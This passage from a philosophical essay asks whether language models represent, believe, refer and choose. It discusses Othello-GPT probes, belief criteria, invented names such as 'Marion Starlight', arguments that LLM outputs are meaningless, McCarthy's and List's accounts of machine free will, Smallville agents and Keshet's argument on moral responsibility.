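This method can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no line lengths appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The model evidently tracked the length in both cases, but in a form the method could detect only when the model had to report the number or use it in further reasoning.

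In its basic form, the method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers call it imperfect and approximate. Their title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They claim that language models share several functions of such a workspace but take no position on whether the models have experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, and they report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that some of it changed in response to their questions. Independent replication would be even more valuable, and it is possible to some extent because readings from models that anyone can download are available online.

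### From a representation to a belief

Claiming that Othello-GPT *believes* E6 is black goes further than claiming that it represents the board. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They accept that on many theories a belief needs no matching internal representation. But they think looking inside is the best approach for language models, because the models' behaviour is limited evidence and researchers can inspect and alter every activation.

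**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about matters where the system ought to have true beliefs. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the system succeeds. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is right for up to 99.6% of squares.

However, a probe can be accurate without detecting the intended property, because other properties may coincide with it in the test data. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. The data included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probe had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. The risk is smaller in Othello, because researchers can calculate the right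 board for any game, but a representation of only what matters for legal moves would also look quite accurate.

**Coherence** requires beliefs to be roughly consistent with one another and to stay the same however a fact is worded. It also requires the system to represent logical combinations, so a system that represents "Paris is in France" and "Proust was French" should be able to represent both together. The evidence for coherence in Othello-GPT is mixed. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, much as different sentences can state the same fact, and probes read the board correctly in nearly all cases. But in the experiment with arbitrary labels, the transformer often treated the same board differently when the moves had come in another order. The probe also always chooses exactly one label per square, which may make the network's representations look more consistent than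 they are. Nobody has reported a state in the network for a combination such as "either C4 or E6 is mine".

**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading works across different subjects. Nanda's labels help meet this criterion, since "mine" and "yours" have the same directions on every turn, while the directions for black and white would have to switch places after every move. Othello can hardly test the criterion further, because the network was trained on only one subject. For language models, there is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite research in which the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. They admit that the requirement is partly for researchers' convenience. A system might track the truth in many unconnected ways, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

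**Use** requires the system to rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief when deciding what to do. The interventions are good evidence that Othello-GPT relies on the board, and they are easy to interpret because the network's task is known. Use is harder to test for beliefs in general, because how a person acts on a belief depends on what they want. Someone who believes it is raining may take an umbrella, stay at home or lie about the weather. Othello-GPT uses the board only to predict moves, so the board does not combine with different goals in this way. The "France" state in Sonnet 4.5 has more varied uses, but the evidence is about answering questions, not acting on preferences.

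By these standards, the network's representation of the Othello board is somewhat belief-like. It is accurate, the network uses it fairly well, it is less coherent, and the standard of uniformity barely applies. It seems reasonable to say that the network keeps track of the board, though calling this a belief is a bit generous.

Herrmann and Levinstein also compare their criteria with three that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for representations of grammar: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Misrepresentation is the hardest of these to establish by experiment. Suppose the probe classifies E6 as "mine" when it is really "yours". The probe may have decoded the network's internal state incorrectly, or the state itself may not match the board. If the network then predicts a move that would be legal only if E6 were "mine", the state probably doesn't match.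 But calling this a mistake assumes that the state is supposed to match the board.

### What a theory of content has to add

A wall of 64 lamps, each off, red or green, could be set up to change by the same rules as Othello discs. If someone recorded which lamps people switched on, the records could be identical to the lists of moves in Othello games. A network trained on those records, starting with the same random weights, would end up identical to Othello-GPT. Every probe and intervention would give the same result for both networks, so no such experiment can determine whether a state is about discs or lamps.

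An informational theory could separate the two cases by what produced the training data, and teleosemantics could do so by how each network's states helped it during training. Even then, the content may not be *discs*. A computer program generated the random games without any actual discs, so the state may be about positions in an abstract game. Its content may also be only the part of the board that determines which moves are legal, rather than the whole board. Training rewarded only correct predictions, which leaves the same sort of uncertainty as in the case of the frog that snaps at small dark things. An interpretationist would choose whichever description best explains the network's behaviour, and the interventions favour a description in terms of squares and whose discs are on them. Someone who thinks content requires consciousness would say that none of these experiments bears on the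 question.

Othello-GPT is still a difficult case for the claim that a computer's states have only derived content. Nobody designed the states that track the board, and the network was using them before anyone had decoded them.

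## Names invented by language models

Experiments on activations study what happens inside a network, but people who use a language model see only the words it produces. When a model makes up a name and uses it for something nobody has called by that name before, it is harder to believe that the model is just passing on an existing meaning. That view is more natural for most of the words a model produces, which had meanings long before anyone built a computer.

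### What a photocopier can pass on

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology that, like a library or a printing press, transmits what people already know and adds nothing of its own. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops a version of this view called bibliotechnism, according to which language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

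The obvious objection is that models constantly write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer by distinguishing two ways a written word can have meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning, because someone with beliefs and intentions produced it. The same word in a later printing of the book has derivative meaning, because it refers to Shakespeare through a chain of causes leading back to what the biographer wrote. Nobody needs to supervise the copying. If a page blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare.

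Suppose a program picks single words at random from its training text and prints them one after another. Each "Shakespeare" it prints is a copy of one that somebody wrote, so it refers to the poet. But if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words would be in that order only by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like sand that the wind had blown into the shape of a sentence.

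A program that swaps the names in whole sentences does better. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. Keeping the grammar is not always enough to make a sentence meaningful, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Choosing each word by the one before it is not enough either. Such a program could print "Shakespeare wrote plays", but "plays" would be connected with "Shakespeare" only through "wrote".

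Lederman and Mahowald suggest that intelligibility is what matters. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Modern models overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, though they would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. So a model's sentences can inherit the meanings of their words from the training text, along with the "glue" that makes them into sentences. This is a good answer to the objection, because a new sentence does not need a new source of meaning.

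### Marion Starlight

The same answer does not work for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to pick a historical person and refer to them by an unrelated, made-up name. They told it to give true facts about the person but never reveal the person's identity, because they would try to guess it. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticizing the French monarchy and played a critical role in the Revolution. It added that Starlight became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction.

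The invented name "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre. If it does, and nobody in the training text had used the name for him, it can't have inherited its reference from that text. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

The evidence is a single exchange, and it is uncertain whom the name refers to. Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre. A person playing this game would pick someone first and then describe them, but a model might produce a consistent description without choosing anyone. Researchers could test this by looking for a state that stands for Robespierre while the model writes about Marion Starlight. They could then swap it for a state that stands for someone else, as Anthropic's researchers did with spiders and ants. If the model's description of Marion Starlight changed to match,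 that would be good evidence that the model was using the name for a particular person.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this doubt. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts, and uses the names to describe the picture. Suppose it draws a boat and calls the sail "Orlo". The name can't get its reference from the training text, because that particular sail did not exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald don't report testing models on this task, but they expected models to manage it because earlier studies had found that models could draw pictures in code and refer to parts of them.

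Neither example requires a new concept. "Marion Starlight" is a new label for someone the training text presumably describes at length, and the sail is a new object that falls under an existing concept. In both cases, the new part seems to be the connection between a word and a thing.

### Four human sources for the new name

If bibliotechnism is true and the new names refer to anything, they must borrow their reference from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

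The names might get their reference from human feedback in later training, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument suggests. But models without such training also produce text that seems meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that these models could also do the naming tasks well enough.

A new name's reference might instead come from the people who built the model. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading still refers to that temperature because the maker intended all its readings to work this way. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same language model for different purposes, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. They find it odd to say that only the chatbot's new names would refer. This is not so odd if Dennett is right about the vending machine, whose state Q came to be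 about different coins when people put the machine to a different use.

The name's reference might also come from the user, who may intend the new name to refer to whoever best fits the description. To rule this out, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a process that feeds random prompts into a model and happens to produce the prompt about a historical person. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. But on their own account a randomly generated prompt means nothing, so it is not obvious that a name invented in reply would refer to anyone.

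The last source is the reader. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that the right interpretation of a text is roughly the one that would give its interpreter the most knowledge. This theory excludes writing by the wind, which is too random to teach anyone anything. But suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the English word "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, yet the frog would not be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising source for bibliotechnists, though they think the theory needs more work to exclude the frog.

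These objections show that none of the four sources is needed in every case, but not that a new name could refer without any of them. The model with random prompts still has makers and readers, and the model built to measure probabilities may still have a user who asks for a name. To remove all four sources, one would need a model without human feedback, built only to score sentences, that responded to a random prompt and whose output nobody ever read. It is much less clear that a new name from such a model would refer to anything.

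A bibliotechnist could also deny that the new names refer but accept that most of what models write has derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this position. A problem for it is that text about Marion Starlight seems as easy to understand as any other text.

### Whether the model intended the name

According to a standard theory from Kripke, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If a language model has intentions, the theory easily explains the names it invents. GPT-4 would have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, just as a novelist might intend a false name to refer to a neighbour.

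Lederman and Mahowald's case for intentions in models depends on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well, and they do not claim outright that models have intentions. They judge such an explanation by its accuracy, the range of situations it covers and how easy it is to use. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to write that Lu holds office hours and reads French. It is much easier to explain this by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor than by describing its training and weights. Attributing beliefs also helps us predict what a model will write after some mistakes. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

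A model that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs by this standard. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, has none either, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its errors better than attributing beliefs to it does. Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs and intentions to modern models, and that the new names add to it. They do not conclude that the models are conscious or especially intelligent, and they note that on many philosophical views fish have beliefs too.

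### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject derivative meaning as well as the model's intentions. Their argument is short:

1. A model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

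Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first step with an example of an ambiguous word. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone around her assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say that Sita said something false. So the meaning of "bat" depends on what she intended, even when everyone else understands it differently.

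Many sentences don't settle who their words refer to. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Even an unambiguous word is a sound or a row of marks that could mean anything in some possible language. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the speaker's intention helps determine which conventions apply.

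These intentions need not be conscious. On this account, a speaker has an implicit intention if an internal representation leads to the words in the right way. If Sita's concept of the flying mammal leads her to say "bat", she means the mammal.

They offer several reasons why models lack even implicit intentions. A model's tokens often do not match meaningful parts of words. "Bat" gets the same numerical code whether it refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The same kind of network can also process images or protein sequences, so in their view nothing indicates to the model that its numbers encode language. And the model learns only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about how tokens go together.

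The point about "bat" is true of the code that enters the network, but not of what the network computes from it. As Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, older systems gave "bank" the same numbers in every sentence, whether it meant a riverbank or a place for money. A modern network replaces these with numbers that depend on the surrounding words.

Under Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, experiments can also help settle the second step. The "spider" state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks like an internal representation that leads to words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the state has many possible interpretations, and that nothing makes it about spiders rather than about a pattern of tokens. This is a serious reply, but the states of Sita's brain also have many possible interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to explain what makes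 her concept about the animal, and the explanation must not also apply to the model.

They also have to explain why people find chatbots so informative. They compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence. A passerby can't help reading it, and in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result *ersatz* meaning. If a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers choose the interpretation that is relevant and likely to teach them something, though there is no fact about which kind of bat the chatbot meant.

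Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, because a photocopier preserves what the author wrote, but they deny that a model does anything similar. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, used equally often, but with completely different meanings. A model trained on this community's writing would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics rather than intelligibility.

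The problem with this test is that a photocopier also fails it, since it would produce the same page whichever language the original was in, even though the copy would still mean what the original meant. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a photocopier leaves the text unchanged, while a model takes apart text from millions of authors and writes something different. The disagreement is then about how far text can be rearranged and still keep its meaning, which neither side can answer precisely.

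### Borrowing a word from other speakers

Several philosophers think that a word can refer without an intention like Sita's behind it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) start from the fact that people can use a name to refer to someone they know almost nothing about. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of their example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Models also get names from people who used those names to refer, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer if the model belongs to their speech community.

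Kripke thought that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as other people do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very undemanding, perhaps only a general intention to take part in the community's language. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but see none that they can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an intention this general would not settle whether a speaker who says "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment.

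Belonging to a community also doesn't explain how "Marion Starlight" can refer to Robespierre. Lucy can borrow "Peano" because others used it first, but nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for him before the model invented it.

Two other replies to Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not appeal to intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system's name can refer to whatever was the main cause of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that "Muhammad" might then always refer to a famous boxer, even when a model is telling some other Muhammad his credit score. The objection again assumes that a network treats a name the same way in every context.

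Steven Piantadosi, who helped design the program that learns number words, and Felix Hill argue that a word's meaning can come from its relations to other words and concepts. "And", for example, might get its meaning from the rule that "A and B" follows from A together with B. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning "and". The pattern amounts to the logical word only if A and B can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's sentences can be either.

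### What words are for

Grindrod thinks that many philosophers have wrongly applied theories of mental content, which are about states of mind, to words, which belong to a language that already exists. People may have needed intentions to establish the language's conventions, but it doesn't follow that every later use of a word needs an intention.

Grindrod adapts two theories to support this. One comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can recognize the named person or thing and add information from their own dealings with it. Consumers only use what producers have made available, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod counts language models as consumers. Evans thought that consumers must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition.

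This is a sensible description of how models use ordinary names, but consumers join an existing practice of using a name, and there was no such practice for "Marion Starlight". The picture of a boat is more interesting because it consists of characters, which are what a language model takes in. It is therefore one of the few things that a model trained only on text might deal with directly enough to be a producer.

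The other theory is Millikan's, applied to language. People keep using a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. Grindrod argues that this function helps explain why a language model produces a sentence, because the model has learned from an enormous record of people using language for these purposes. The function plays no part in explaining a sentence that an ant traces in the sand. Grindrod concedes that the explanation works very differently for a model than for a person. A new name has no such record, though a defender could appeal to the long history of people introducing names in sentences like those about Marion Starlight.

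In 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objected that even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to models, it does not show whether they produce their sentences *intentionally*, so it can't justify crediting them with mental states. This is correct, but Grindrod argued only that the outputs have meaning, and could accept the objection. The paper also discusses Attah's proposal that models have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they have some freedom within a system of choices. It questions whether a wide range of possible outputs is enough for this. That doubt seems right, since a random number generator also has a wide range of possible outputs.

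### Reference by design

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, explains reference by the intentions of a system's makers. He imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account and get automatic messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The general intentions of the programmers and the bank's staff are enough. A thermostat's reading of 70.3°F can likewise be true because people designed the device to give true readings. Wheeler argues that a language model's sentences can also be true or false because its designers meant it to give true and relevant answers and largely succeeded.

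Wheeler replies to Steffen Koch, who argues that models inherit reference directly from the people who wrote their training text. In Koch's view, a model's design takes the place of a human speaker's intention by making the model use words as those people did. Wheeler objects that the training text only supplies data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where it doesn't matter what the philosophers meant. He cites ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works as support, treating them as summaries of public information rather than introspection. Those descriptions are weak evidence on a disputed question, and the comparison with counting seems to understate what a network can learn from predicting text. Wheeler himself says that a trained model has implicitly acquired a semantics.

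Wheeler's own view explains "Marion Starlight" better than the appeals to a speech community or a naming practice. The designers wanted ChatGPT to do what people ask, which includes making up names, so their intention covers a name they never thought of, just as a thermometer maker's intention covers a new temperature. This explanation does not extend to a model built only to score sentences. Wheeler could accept that limit, since he also says that an exact copy of a language model that arose by accident would not state any truths.

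| | Do a model's words refer? | What makes them refer | Step rejected in the argument for meaninglessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | Nothing | None |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes for familiar names, plausibly for new ones | The training text, and perhaps the model's intentions for new names | The first for familiar words, and the second if interpretationism is true |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to the speech community | The history of the word | The first, or the second if a very undemanding intention is enough |
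| Grindrod | Yes | The naming practice or the word's function | The first |
| Wheeler | Yes | The designers' intentions | The second, if designers' intentions count, or the first if the intentions must be the model's |

### Words that refer and speakers who mean something

The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet even though the photocopier refers to no one. Similarly, all the accounts that credit a model's words with meaning could be true even if the model means nothing by them, unless the model's own intentions give the words their reference.

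According to Paul Grice's theory, a speaker who means something intends the audience to respond in a certain way, to recognize this intention, and to respond partly because they recognize it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, accepts that language models do not have these layered intentions but denies that taking part in a language requires them. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without them, and "I now pronounce you" takes effect at a wedding partly because of the speaker's role. Leighton also warns against inferring from models' lack of these intentions that their words are not about anything. And if someone asks a model to draft an email and then sends it, that person means what the email says.

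Leighton also gives a less convincing example, in which someone absentmindedly scribbles "It's raining" with no wish to communicate, and a passerby reads the note and acts on it. This shows that the note is useful, but the croak of Lederman and Mahowald's frog is useful in the same way. If the note means something and the croak does not, that is probably because the note is in English, as Grindrod's account would suggest.

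A person who says "Shakespeare" uses a word whose reference other people established, but nobody concludes that her thoughts have only derived content. So even if all of a model's words have derivative meaning, the internal states that produce them might have content of their own. Conversely, finding a state that tracked Robespierre would not show that GPT-4 meant anything by "Marion Starlight". By Grice's standard, GPT-4 would also need to intend something about its reader. The guessing game would be a good place to look for such an intention, because a good player has to choose facts that make the answer guessable without giving it away, and change them as the guesser gets closer.

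## A robot that represents what it could do

To play the guessing game well, a person compares the facts they could reveal and picks one. A machine that plays it well may be doing something similar, or it may produce suitable words without comparing anything. John McCarthy, who had sided with Collins about what matter can do, thought that useful robots would have to compare their options and also know that they had them.

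### "I can, but I won't"

In *Free Will, Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) distinguishes having choices from being conscious of having them. He wanted to know which kinds of free will would make robots more useful, so he set aside credit and blame. As a compatibilist, he thought a choice can be free even if prior causes determined it. He credits the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

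On his account, what an agent can do depends on its place in the world. To find out what one part of a system can do, he imagines disconnecting its outputs and letting someone else supply them. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of outputs would lead to it, even if the part won't actually produce that sequence.

His example has three tiny machines, each with a number that starts at 0. At every step, the second machine adds to its number whatever the first machine sends it, plus twice whatever the third sends. The first machine sends 2 at the start and 1 at every later step, while the third always sends 0. The second machine's number therefore goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1. If the first machine had sent 1 at the start, it would have become 1. So the first machine could make the second's number 1, although it won't. The third machine couldn't, because the first machine's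 2 takes the number past 1 whatever the third sends, and the number never goes down.

Everything in this system happens by fixed rules, yet the first machine can do something it won't do. A critic may say that this is a weak sense of "can", since the answer depends on where one disconnects the outputs. If we disconnect a person at the joints, the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If we disconnect the nerves that lead to the muscles, the person can't jump over a building but can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. McCarthy accepts this and thinks people use different senses of "can" on different occasions, which seems right.

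By this test, even very simple machines have choices. A thermostat's output could be "on" or "off", so it can heat the room or leave it cold. McCarthy credits a chess program with a little free will and a car with none because the program considers alternatives, which the test does not require.

To show how a machine could represent its alternatives, he uses a few rules of logic. Suppose that a delivery robot has 40 units of charge. Delivering its parcel takes 30 units and returning to the charger takes 15, so if it delivers now, it will get stranded. If it charges first, the parcel will be ten minutes late. The robot's program contains two of McCarthy's rules, where $s$ is the present situation and $a$ and $a'$ are actions:

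$$\text{Possible}(a, s) \rightarrow \text{Can}(\text{Result}(a, s), s)$$

$$\text{Can}(\text{Result}(a, s), s) \wedge \text{Result}(a', s) <_{\text{good}} \text{Result}(a, s) \rightarrow \neg\text{WillDo}(a', s)$$

According to the first rule, if an action is possible, the robot can bring about its result. According to the second, the robot won't take an action if it can get a better result by taking another. It then reasons as follows:

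1. Delivering now and charging first are both possible, so the robot can bring about either result.
2. Its ranking puts a stranded robot below a late parcel.
3. So it will not deliver now.

The program now contains both $\text{Can}(\text{Result}(\text{deliver}, s), s)$ and $\neg\text{WillDo}(\text{deliver}, s)$, or "I can deliver now, but I won't."

A simpler robot might have a switch that sends it to the charger whenever it has less than 45 units left. It would do the same thing in this situation, and by McCarthy's test it has the same choices. But nothing inside it represents the delivery it doesn't make. The first robot does represent that delivery, and can use the representation later, for example to work out that it could have delivered on time if it had charged overnight. McCarthy thought that robots would need to reason about missed opportunities and about how to have more options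 in future. Ordinary chess programs could not do this, because they scored moves one at a time and never reasoned about the set of available moves. Human players reason about that set when they try to "cramp" an opponent, leaving few moves that are not disastrous.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes had suggested that complexity makes human actions seem free. McCarthy's rules are good evidence that a fairly simple machine can represent an option it will reject. They don't show that the robot understands what delivering is, since the programmers chose the word "deliver" and gave it its role in the program.

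### Turing on chance and free will

McCarthy also agreed that adding chance to a system makes no difference to its free will. Turing held similar views. In a 1951 radio broadcast quoted by Proudfoot, he asked how a computer's completely determined behaviour could be like that of a brain, which seems to involve free will. He thought that the feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that people might really have free will although their behaviour cannot reveal it. In the second case, a machine that imitated a person would be "a mere sham". Turing did not know how to decide between the two, but he was certain that a machine that imitated a brain would have to *appear* to have free will.

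He said one way to achieve this was to connect the machine to something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but that doing so was not really necessary, because a fully determined machine can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. In an earlier report he had suggested using the digits of pi. In 1950 he noted that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself".

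Proudfoot concludes that Turing thought of free will much as many philosophers think of colour. They hold that an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, even though its particles have no colour. Similarly, on Proudfoot's reading, a machine has free will if it appears to have it to a suitable observer, such as a teacher who knows nothing about the machine's engineering. Jack Copeland reads Turing more cautiously, as saying only that a deterministic machine could convincingly imitate free will.

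On either reading, the comparison with colour has a weakness. People still see red paint as red after learning how it reflects light, but they may stop seeing the delivery robot as free once they learn how it works. Proudfoot can reply that the engineer is not a normal observer, but it is hard to see why not knowing how the robot works should make someone a better judge of whether it is free.

### List's three conditions

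The philosopher Christian List gives an account that does not depend on ignorance. According to List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, an entity has free will if and only if it meets these conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
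- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List's test for these conditions is whether we can explain the system's behaviour properly without treating it as an agent with options and control over its actions. If we can't, it has free will in a practical sense, even if its behaviour is predictable. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it.

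Many compatibilists hold that a free agent need not have alternative possibilities. List thinks they are part of the ordinary idea of free will, so he has to show that computers following deterministic rules can have them. He does this by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a robot's circuits could be in either of two states, $m_1$ and $m_2$, which both correspond to the same beliefs and goals, $M$. From $m_1$ the robot always turns left, and from $m_2$ it always turns right. Only one next step is ever possible if we describe the robot by its circuits, but both turns are possible if we describe it by its beliefs and goals.

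This shows that possibilities can depend on the level of description, but that isn't enough for choice, because the same is true of a spinning coin. List can answer that a coin fails his other conditions. A harder case for him is an agent like the delivery robot, whose beliefs and goals settle what it will do. List would say that the robot's options are real if we need to mention them to explain its behaviour. McCarthy's "can" seems to fit this case better, since it allows a robot to have an option even when the robot's ranking guarantees that it won't take that option.

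List and McCarthy also disagree about simple programs. List denies that a chess computer has free will, because we could describe it without mentioning choice, as a system that goes from one position to the next by a fixed rule. He admits in a footnote that this may not eliminate choice if the rule has to refer to the program's goals. And if any complete description without choices were enough to rule out free will, people might lack it too. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can predict a chess program's moves by following its electronics, and perhaps they could do the same with neurons. List argues more convincingly that an explanation can predict everything and still leave out something important. A record of neural events, for example, would not show that someone raised an arm *in order to vote*.

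Causal control is the easiest of the three conditions to test by experiment. List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. This intention makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised his arm in similar circumstances where he had the intention. Researchers can test the same two claims about a machine by removing or inserting a state and seeing what the machine does.

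### Agents that store their beliefs in English

There is more dispute over whether any current system has beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses "language agents", for which the case is unusually strong. A language agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that keeps text files, which record in English what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do.

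Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident began with a short text about their job, relationships and goals. As the residents moved around the town, the program added descriptions of what they encountered to their files. It used GPT-3.5 to score how important each memory was, draw general conclusions and write a plan for the day, which could change as events unfolded. One resident, whose starting text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every other resident and asked what activities they would like. Their answers affected the plans.

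Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check such agents against the main theories of belief and desire. If having a desire means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy it, given one's beliefs, the party planner wanted a party. Interpretationists should agree, because nothing other than that desire unifies the agent's many conversations. Fodor required beliefs and desires to be internal states that have content, cause behaviour and largely obey the generalizations of ordinary psychology. The sentences in the agents' files seem to meet these conditions, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agents have a language of thought, which is English.

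Some theories give a different answer. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that belief partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. On another theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen. A theory that defines belief by the details of human psychology might also exclude language agents, because their internal workings are so different from those of humans.

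Actors give another reason for doubt. An actor whose script says he wants to kill the king will behave that way on stage without wanting to kill anyone. Similarly, the sentence "You desire to plan a party" may lead a language model to write what a party planner would do. But the actor has other desires, such as to perform well and go home, which explain why he takes the part and why he stops when the play ends. If a language agent has no such desires, the goal in its file is the best candidate for what it wants.

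The files also make List's condition of causal control easy to check. If a researcher replaced "Valentine's Day party" with "chess tournament" and the agent started inviting people to play chess, the sentence would clearly be affecting the agent's behavior. It is less clear that the sentence means anything to the agent, because the English words had their meanings before anyone put them in a file. If beliefs need original content, we would also need to know whether the model's internal states have it.

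### Keshet's argument

Keshet thinks that they do not. Keshet sets out his full argument in five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs original content and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack original content and the capacity to take their actions as their own.
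5. So they are not free in the relevant sense and cannot be morally responsible.

He supports the first step by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, and only the deceiver is to blame. The comparison is convincing, but people also blame a driver who forgets to check the mirror, and forgetting doesn't seem to express a commitment. The step is also only about responsibility, and List thinks that complex animals can choose freely without being morally responsible, because responsibility also requires moral thinking.

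The second step is plausible for a person's promises. Companies may be a counterexample, since a company can bind itself by a contract even though the contract's words get their meaning from people. Keshet could answer that the people in the company take on the commitment. List disagrees because he thinks well-organized groups can be agents with free will of their own.

Keshet's third step treats free will as acting for reasons and owning one's actions, which he says is compatible with determinism. McCarthy and List would welcome that. But the argument then has to show that language models don't respond to reasons or own their outputs, and can't rely on the fact that their computations are deterministic.

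The argument therefore depends on the fourth step. Keshet is right that randomness adds no authorship, but if a model chooses, it does so before the random draw.

Keshet's other main argument concerns how developers train models. He points out that a model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than its own, and says that sampling plays no part in training. This describes the first stage well, but later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and the training program adjusts the weights according to how well they score. Keshet leaves out this later stage, where a model's own outputs shape its later behaviour.

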